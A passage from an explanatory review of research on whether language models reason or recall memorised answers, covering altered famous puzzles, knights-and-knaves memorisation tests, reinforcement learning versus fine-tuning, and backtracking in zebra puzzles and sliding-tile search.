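OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it also used remainders. It showed that the remainders didn't rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that the chameleons could reach one, which doesn't follow. Neither model mentioned that two equal groups can pair off.

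### How often the old solution came back

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. Scores fell less for newer models, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3.

Four people checked the answers for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found some in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 answers and in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Answers that contained them weren't always wrong, as o1's answer to the chameleon puzzle shows, but most wrong answers contained them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 trivial puzzles wrong. Thirty of those answers included something from the original, and 20 of them gave almost exactly the original solution.

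Some models worked out the fact that made the puzzle easy and then ignored it. In a river-crossing puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, and in the trivial version their boat can carry 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit. It then said they couldn't all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and planned five crossings.

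In another puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, and the solver must say how many ducks there are. The answer is five, but o1 answered three, which is the answer to the original riddle about ducks in a row. It explained that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

### The same easy puzzles in new words

These results could still mean that the models are bad at easy puzzles of this kind, whatever the wording. To test this, Malek and colleagues chose 64 trivial puzzles with simple answers and had o1 and a Gemini model rewrite them in new settings, like the one with the football fans. The researchers then checked the rewritten puzzles and edited some. All nine models in this test did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the trivial puzzles they came from. The table shows results for six of the models.

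| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

A trivial puzzle and its reworded version need the same reasoning. If a model can solve the version about football fans but not the one about chameleons, it can do the reasoning, but something about the familiar wording interferes. The most likely cause is the memorized solution to the original puzzle, which the annotators had already found in many of the answers.

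The way the researchers selected the puzzles probably exaggerates the difference, though. People making the trivial versions were told to check that large models still gave the original answer or used the original solution, and to try again if they didn't. A reworded version, however, was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. So the reworded puzzles would probably have looked easier even if the wording made no difference. This makes the gains in the table a poor measure of how much misplaced recall contributes. But misplaced recall is still the best explanation for many of the failures, because the selection can't explain why pieces of the original solutions kept turning up in wrong answers.

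Recall also leaves many of the failures unexplained. The reworded puzzles were supposed to be obvious, but o1 solved only 59%. The o3 model failed 16 of the 64 puzzles in their familiar wording and still failed 13 after rewording. The models may have matched the reworded puzzles to famous ones by their structure, or treated every puzzle as hard. Some of the questions may also have been unclear. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

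### Is the model correcting a typing error?

Someone who sends a model a famous puzzle with one number changed may have copied it wrongly. A helpful model might treat the change as a mistake and answer the original puzzle, and its response would look the same as if it had missed the change and recalled the known answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals, but o3 got only 59.7% of the altered versions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the altered version they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4,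 and one wrote that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That was a reasonable guess, given how odd the altered sentence is.

The models' answers to another puzzle are harder to defend. A condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. The altered version says three days. The models' answer was still the lions, with the false explanation that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The official answer is debatable too, since it relies on the fires being in a fireplace. But even if the models treated "days" as a typing error for "years", that wouldn't explain the false claim about lions.

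Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the typing-error explanation in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They wrote 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the solver must say when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. On average, models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems. When the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording, the gap was still 47 points. o1 improved more than most, from 30% to 41%.

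So the assumption of a typing error probably explains only a small part of the failures, unless the models ignored the notice. The notice also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%. Some models became so strict about wording that, when a problem asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

Other prompts have had similarly modest effects. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, to avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and to check the answer against the question. This raised the scores of five small open models by 5 to 10 points.

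Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found models treating even explicit warnings as mistakes. One of their puzzles stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model decided this was a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another, a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits would never change. A model took this to mean "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous puzzle about breeding rabbits.

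### Memory and the choice of strategy

The riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered the original riddles, so it can show the effect of memory more directly. Each model answered every original and altered riddle ten times, which gave 5,313 usable answers. In the table, a riddle counts as recalled if the model's continuation closely matched the original wording.

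| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorized fewer riddles than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and did better on the altered ones. Across all nine models, when a model could reproduce a riddle one standard deviation more closely, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

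Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It had memorised as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to the altered versions, compared with 78% for Opus. So a stored answer makes this mistake more likely but not inevitable. The model also has to choose a strategy by checking whether the stored answer fits the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at this. The experiment doesn't show why. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 47% of the altered riddles right, so the weakness isn't permanent in Google's models.

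One defence of the other models is that expecting a trick is sensible, because nearly every riddle in their training data had one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed a trick. That reply is fair, because expecting a trick is useful when a question is ambiguous, and the question about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday is unambiguous.

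### Would people do better?

People also fall for altered riddles, but in this experiment they did so much less often than the models. The 100 participants each answered three originals and three altered versions on paper, with no time limit. They looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers to the altered versions, compared with 49.7% for the models.

This comparison favours people more than it seems to. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, and the others solved only about half of the originals. Most of them had no memorised answer to misapply, whereas the models often did. The results show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not how well people who know them by heart would do.

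People who know the original puzzle might well do worse on the altered one. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect, and Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-jar puzzles. After practising a long method on several puzzles, many of his participants kept using it on later ones that had a much shorter solution. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for the same effect in medical diagnosis, using altered cases in which subtle evidence should overturn the model's first impression. Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with its first impression 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models.

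Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also write that models do significantly worse than humans on altered puzzles, but they give no scores for people solving the puzzles. The "human" accuracy in their charts is the models' accuracy, as graded by people.

Another version of the objection is that people get caught out because they aren't expecting a trick question, and would do better with a warning. Yan and colleagues gave models the equivalent of a warning by showing them five other altered problems with the correct solutions before asking the question. The scores of nine leading models rose by about 10 points on average, and o1's rose from 30% to 44%. When the researchers instead showed the original problem with its solution and added the notice about literal wording, o1 reached 49%, still well below the 86% it scored on the original problems without help.

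### More reasoning did not reliably help

Reasoning models may be more likely to notice the change because they can reread the question and check their answers. Comparisons between different models seem to support this. On the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. But o3 is also newer and differs from GPT-4o in other ways, so reasoning may not fully explain the gap.

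Some models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, which allows a fairer comparison. Jang and colleagues tested such models on 80 trivial questions made by altering ten famous puzzles. With extended reasoning, scores fell from 73% to 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 68% to 37% for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. Yan and colleagues found almost no difference for two models they tested in both modes.

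Qwen3-32B usually noticed the change. Jang and colleagues had another language model read the beginning of each chain of thought, and it judged that Qwen had understood the altered conditions in 96% of its attempts. Yet Qwen got only 37% right, so it must often have understood the question and then reasoned its way back to the famous puzzle. The test used only ten underlying puzzles, so the exact scores may not carry over to others, but the result is strong evidence that the models weren't just reading carelessly.

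All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The newest models can solve many puzzles written by people. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. Those puzzles were unaltered, however, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 would notice a change to a puzzle it already knew.

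## Knights and knaves: testing memory and reasoning in the same model

Experiments with famous puzzles are limited because outsiders can rarely tell exactly what a model memorised during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating new puzzles, training a model on some of them and testing it on the rest.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles, which the logician Raymond Smullyan named in 1978, suit this purpose well. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If A is a knave, A's statement is false, so B is a knight. But then B's statement is true, which makes A a knight, a contradiction. So A must be a knight and B a knave, which fits because B's statement is false.

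The same method works for any number of people, since each person is a knight if and only if that person's statement is true. Two people have 4 possible combinations of roles, and eight people have 256. A solver can check every combination, or assume one person's role, follow the consequences and backtrack after a contradiction. Larger constraint puzzles, such as Sudoku, can need far more backtracking.

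### A score for memorisation

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that generates puzzles with two to eight people and exactly one solution. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, so a model is very unlikely to see the same one twice by chance.

The program also makes perturbed versions of each puzzle. Some change only the wording, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements. Others replace all or part of one person's statement so that the answer changes but the difficulty stays roughly the same. In the puzzle above, B might instead say "At least one of us is a knight". A can't be a knight, because B would then be a knave telling the truth. So A is the knave and B is the knight, and a model that repeated the original answer from memory would get both roles wrong.

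The memorisation score combines two numbers:

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 of its 100 training puzzles, but only 36 of those 90 after the change. Its consistency is 0.4 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, which means it solves 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

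A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy. Occasional mistakes can also raise the score. If a model has no memory of the puzzles and solves each one, original or perturbed, with probability *a*, it will score *a*(1 − *a*) on average. That is 0.09 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and it cannot exceed 0.25. A much higher score is hard to explain without memorisation, as long as the perturbed puzzles are no harder than the originals.

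### Memorising and learning at the same time

Apart from o1, no model that Xie and colleagues tested solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. They then fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of a single size. The training examples included worked solutions in some runs and only the final answers in others.

Both models memorised heavily. GPT-4o-mini got nearly all of its easier training puzzles right, and memorisation scores on eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5, twice the maximum that careless mistakes alone could produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not seen.

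But the models also improved on unseen puzzles, usually even when these had more or fewer people than the training puzzles. In the largest experiment, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy on unseen eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%, and it solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Random guessing would solve only one in 256 eight-person puzzles, so neither guessing nor looking up stored answers can explain the improvement.

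Memorisation and reasoning can increase together because the memorisation score depends on both accuracy and consistency. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails the altered twins of 80% of those, which gives a score of 0.16. Later it solves all of them and fails half the twins, which gives 0.5. The score has tripled, but the model is also more likely to solve the twin of a puzzle it has solved. Xie and colleagues found this pattern during training.

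It is less clear that the models learned a general procedure. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the fine-tuned models got almost every puzzle wrong, even though the same method still works. The researchers suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. The same program also generated all the training and test puzzles, so the models may have learned some of its regularities, as BERT did in the experiment that Fodor describes. The researchers say the models may also use shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles.

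One of their arguments that the models learned to reason is weaker than it looks. Llama improved even when every answer in its training set got at least one role wrong, and they suggest that it learned from the roles that were still right. But in a five-person puzzle, only two of the five roles were right on average, fewer than random guessing would get right. Llama may mainly have learned how to present an answer. Before training, it solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, while random guessing would have solved one in eight. GPT-4o-mini, which solved 42% of the three-person puzzles before training, did not improve when all its training answers were wrong.

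The researchers also tried to predict which of the solved puzzles a model could still solve after a change to the puzzle. For GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions, they used a simple classifier based on features such as the length and vocabulary of the text. Given one puzzle the model could still solve and one it could not, the classifier would correctly tell which was which about 79% of the time. So the model seems to have relied on memory for some puzzles and on a more robust method for others.

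### From logic puzzles to competition mathematics

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own attempts, whereas fine-tuning gives it solutions to imitate. In *Logic-RL*, a different group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about three to seven people. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. The model gained or lost another point depending on whether it followed the required format, which included writing out its reasoning.

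| People in the puzzle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 (not in the training set) | 1% | 67% |

The model's responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 training steps, and the model increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. These habits developed gradually, but some were visible by step 10, so the model probably had them to some degree before this training began.

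Accuracy also rose on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a model that first solved 4 problems in 100 would solve 9 after a gain of 125%. The problems date from 2021 to 2024, so contamination is possible too. Still, the training puzzles about liars contain no competition mathematics, and the gains most likely came from habits, such as checking, that were useful in both.

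*Logic-RL* used the same memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning quickly raised the score but improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly, while reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more with little or no extra memorisation. The paper's summary, that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, goes too far, because GPT-4o-mini generalised well after fine-tuning on 10,000 puzzles. The fine-tuned model in *Logic-RL* was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on the shortest correct solutions from the original model, which could solve very few of the hard puzzles.

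Scores from the two groups aren't directly comparable. The first group reported that o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles, but *Logic-RL* reports 20%. The groups may have used different versions of the model, different prompts or different marking methods.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model that improves from 1% to 67% may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to use a method it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming. They used pass@k to see which problems each model could solve given many attempts.

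Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems that were not in its training set.

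| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given enough attempts, a trained model could solve 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and the base model could solve those 19 and 4 more. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

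A model may guess the right answer if it has enough attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to six AIME problems that it rarely solved, and judged that five had at least one correct chain of thought.

Their checking was not perfect. In one of the two solutions they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later writes 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. But the same pattern appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely to succeed, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

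Random guessing would solve an eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle within 256 attempts about 63% of the time. A high pass@256 for the original Qwen model would therefore not show that it could solve these puzzles by reasoning before the *Logic-RL* training.

Reinforcement learning might be limited in this way because, if every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful attempts to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that a family of these methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

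Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, doesn't have this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A small model can therefore learn new methods, but it may need examples of them first.

### Replies and newer evidence

One reply is that pass@k counts right answers reached through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires the chain of thought to be correct. The paper argues that the training does promote correct reasoning by that measure.

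A deeper objection is that improving existing skills can produce a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps that a model can already do, which allows it to build long solutions that it could not produce before. By the formula for slips, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 100-step solution about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but sampling from the original model would almost never have produced the complete solution.

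The type of reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Ordinary rewards failed to teach it, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities, but the challenge is weak because a model with a 0.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time. The result does show that a method can be too rare for ordinary training to reinforce.

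The newest results, from November 2026, still conflict. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14B model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on tasks in which a model acts, gets the result and acts again, trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held across several training algorithms and types of model. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might overcome the limit they found.

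In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1B model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted mistakes in its solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier worked about equally well at every stage, which they take as evidence that the training did not change how the model represents errors.

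However, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. This is a difference of only three problems out of the 128 in that test, and the first measurement came after 200 steps of training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

These results best fit the survey's position that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what longer training does for the largest models.

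### What models take from their training documents

If reinforcement learning often builds on methods that a model already has, those methods must come from its earlier training on text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated which training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

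Measuring a document's influence exactly would require removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changes, which would take far too much computation. The researchers instead used a statistical approximation to estimate how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer, including its written reasoning. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones.

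Among the 500 most influential documents, the researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

The documents that influenced mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance:

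slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

For all 20 of these questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave this procedure as a formula or as computer code. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. There was mostly no such overlap among factual questions, or among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

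The missing answers might not have been in the 5 million documents at all. This is unlikely to be the main reason for arithmetic, because the researchers found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 questions in documents ranked below the top 500. For slopes and equations, they found very few answers anywhere in the sample, so their absence from the top documents is less informative.

The sample was also only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to change their conclusion, since the documents they found were clearly relevant. But they chose types of problem the models could solve at least 80% of the time, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when models fail. They also don't deny that a model may retrieve the answer to a reasoning question if that answer appeared often enough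 in training.

These findings make it hard to treat retrieval and reasoning as opposites. A model that calculates a slope applies a remembered procedure to new numbers, as a person does in long division. This and recalling a mountain's height can both be called retrieval, but for new puzzles it matters whether the model has stored an answer or a method. A stored answer to a knights-and-knaves puzzle is useless once a changed statement reverses the roles, while a method of assuming roles and looking for contradictions should still work, even with more people. A model may also have learned part of such a method but tied it to the wrong detail, such as the word "knight". It will then do well on thousands of new puzzles but fail when knights are the liars.

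## Zebra grids, Sudoku and mazes: puzzles that need backtracking

A knights-and-knaves puzzle about eight people has 256 possible answers, few enough to check one by one. Zebra puzzles soon become far too large for that. Several people, each with a different name, drink, hobby and so on, live in a row of houses, and the solver must use a list of clues to work out who lives where and who has what. The name comes from a famous version that asks who owns the zebra.

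In a small example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in houses 1, 2 and 3, numbered from left to right. One of them cooks, one gardens and one takes photographs. One drinks tea, one milk and one water. The clues are:

- Eric lives somewhere to the left of Peter.
- The cook lives somewhere to the left of the gardener.
- Eric is not the cook.
- Peter is not the gardener.
- The tea drinker lives next door to Peter.
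- The tea drinker lives next door to the photographer.
- The milk drinker lives somewhere to the left of the water drinker.

No single clue puts anyone in a particular house, so the solver has to guess. Eric must live in house 1 or 2, and the solver tries house 1 first. The cook can't live there, because Eric isn't the cook, and can't live in house 3, because the gardener lives somewhere to the cook's right. So the cook is in house 2, the gardener in house 3 and the photographer in house 1. Peter isn't the gardener, so he lives in house 2. The tea drinker lives next door to the photographer, so the tea drinker must also be in house 2. But the tea drinker lives next door to Peter, not in his house, so Eric can't live in house 1.

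The solver therefore goes back and puts Eric in house 2. Peter must then live in house 3 and Arnold in house 1. Arnold must be the cook. Peter isn't the gardener, so he is the photographer and Eric is the gardener. Eric drinks tea, Arnold milk and Peter water, which fits every clue.

This mixture of deduction, guessing and backtracking is called constraint search. A language model can't erase what it has written, but it can write that a guess has failed and continue from an earlier point. To do so, it needs room for a chain of thought.

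### Measuring how much backtracking a puzzle needs

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 zebra puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as name or drink. For each puzzle, a program filled in a random grid, listed clues that were true of it, and removed clues as long as the puzzle still had only one solution.

They measured difficulty in two ways. The first was the number of possible grids. With N houses, the values of one attribute can go in N! different orders, so M attributes allow

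(N!)ᴹ grids.

The example above has (3!)³ = 216 possible arrangements. A puzzle with four houses and five attributes has about 8 million, and one with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

A puzzle with many possible grids can still be easy if the clues lead straight to the answer. So Lin and colleagues ran every puzzle through Z3, a constraint solver, and counted its conflicts, the contradictions that forced it to backtrack. The count depends partly on luck, since a solver that first puts Eric in house 1 meets one conflict and one that starts with house 2 meets none, so they averaged it over 32 runs. Their three-house example can be solved without guessing. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, who isn't in house 2 and so must be in house 3, and everything else follows from that.

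The number of conflicts depends on the solver as well as the puzzle, since a solver with better deduction rules needs fewer guesses. It still measures backtracking more directly than grid size does.

### How accuracy fell on larger grids

Each model saw one worked example and then had to fill in every cell of the grid correctly.

| Model | Under 1,000 possible grids | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
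|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result, which somewhat inflates its scores. But this effect is far too small to explain the gap between the reasoning models and the others.

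Accuracy also fell as the number of Z3 conflicts rose, and most models struggled with puzzles that had more than 20. Lin and colleagues call this the "curse of complexity". The fall alone doesn't show that backtracking is the problem, since larger puzzles also have more cells to get wrong. The results from giving the models more resources are more informative.

Making the model larger helped only on small puzzles. Llama 3.1 405B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, solved twice as many puzzles in the easiest group, but both models solved almost none of the puzzles with more than a million possible grids.

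### Many short attempts or one long one

GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one attempt. When it had 128 attempts at each, at least one was correct for 69.1% of the puzzles. For puzzles with between 1 million and 10 billion possible grids, the figure rose from 2.5% to 49%. GPT-4o must have had a method that sometimes worked, because 128 random guesses among even a million grids would succeed only about once in 8,000 puzzles.

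Some of the puzzles in that group were evidently far too hard for the model, so its failures weren't just bad luck. If it had had the same 2.5% chance on every puzzle, 128 attempts at each would have solved 96% of them.

A finished grid is easy to check against the clues, but GPT-4o was bad at finding its own mistakes. When the researchers told it that its answer might be wrong and asked it to correct any errors, its score rose only from 31.7% to 33.0%, and a second review lowered it to 32.1%. Choosing by majority vote among 32 attempts instead raised the score to 38.0%, and using 128 attempts did not improve on that.

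Longer reasoning was more effective. On average, o1-preview wrote 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle and solved 71.4%, whereas GPT-4o wrote 544 tokens per attempt. GPT-4o's 128 attempts used about 70,000 tokens, 13 times as many as o1-preview used for a slightly better result. The two models also differ in their training, but this result would be expected if backtracking matters, because a long attempt can use what its failed guesses have ruled out, while each new attempt starts over. In the summaries of its reasoning, o1 returned to the clues and corrected earlier steps.

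For puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer even as the puzzles got harder. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of its capacity for reasoning, but it may also have learned to stop at about that length. Either way, at 400 tokens per conflict, a puzzle with 60 conflicts would need 24,000 tokens, and a model that stops at half of that has to guess the rest. This looks like a search that ends too early rather than an inability to search.

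### Leaving the search to a program

If search is the main obstacle, models should do much better when another program does the searching. *Logic.py* (2025) had a model translate each zebra puzzle into a formal description, which it passed to a constraint solver. This raised accuracy on the *ZebraLogic* puzzles from 24.9% to 91.4%. Accuracy on the harder puzzles was 88.9%, compared with 60.8% for o1-preview working alone. The solver could only work with what the model had written, so the model must have understood nearly all the clues. Without the solver, it couldn't reliably find the grid that satisfied them.

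A model can also write a program to do the search. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (2024) tested this on SearchBench, a set of 1,107 puzzles of 11 kinds, including versions of water jugs, sliding tiles and route planning. GPT-4 solved 1.4% of the puzzles when it reasoned in words and 11.7% when it wrote code. When o1-preview reasoned in words, it solved 18.6%.

GPT-4 did much better when the prompt contained examples of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest value of

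f = g + h,

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The other partial solutions stay on the list, so the program can return to them if the current one turns out badly. With these examples, several tries and automatic tests to reject broken programs, GPT-4 solved 57.1% of the puzzles.

The paper attributes the failures in words to language models producing text one token at a time, with no way to revise. This can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview produces text in the same way and solved 13 times as many puzzles as GPT-4.

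GPT-4 also made mistakes when it wrote search programs. The researchers examined 50 programs whose answers weren't optimal. Only 13% of the route-finding programs correctly recorded the squares visited, and the model often left out the starting square. In the other puzzles, the most common mistake was describing the goal wrongly, perhaps because the goals differed from those in the familiar versions.

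### Sliding tiles one move at a time

The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a 3 × 3 board. The solver slides tiles into the space until they are in order. None of the 181,440 solvable positions needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 random positions to four models and did not allow them to run code.

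GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when its prompt included worked examples of a simple search and it wrote the whole list of moves in one answer. After a failure, it got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position, with a note on what had gone wrong and the smallest number of moves that would solve the puzzle. This raised its score to 68%. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, although 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini never scored above 18%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

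Many answers contained illegal moves, which suggests that the models had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling therefore had a program track the board for the model. The program gave the model the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, and prompted it for one move. It then made that move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times.

No model solved any of the puzzles this way. In every run, GPT-5-Thinking returned to a board it had already visited. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of its runs and Llama in 86%. The researchers conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are valid.

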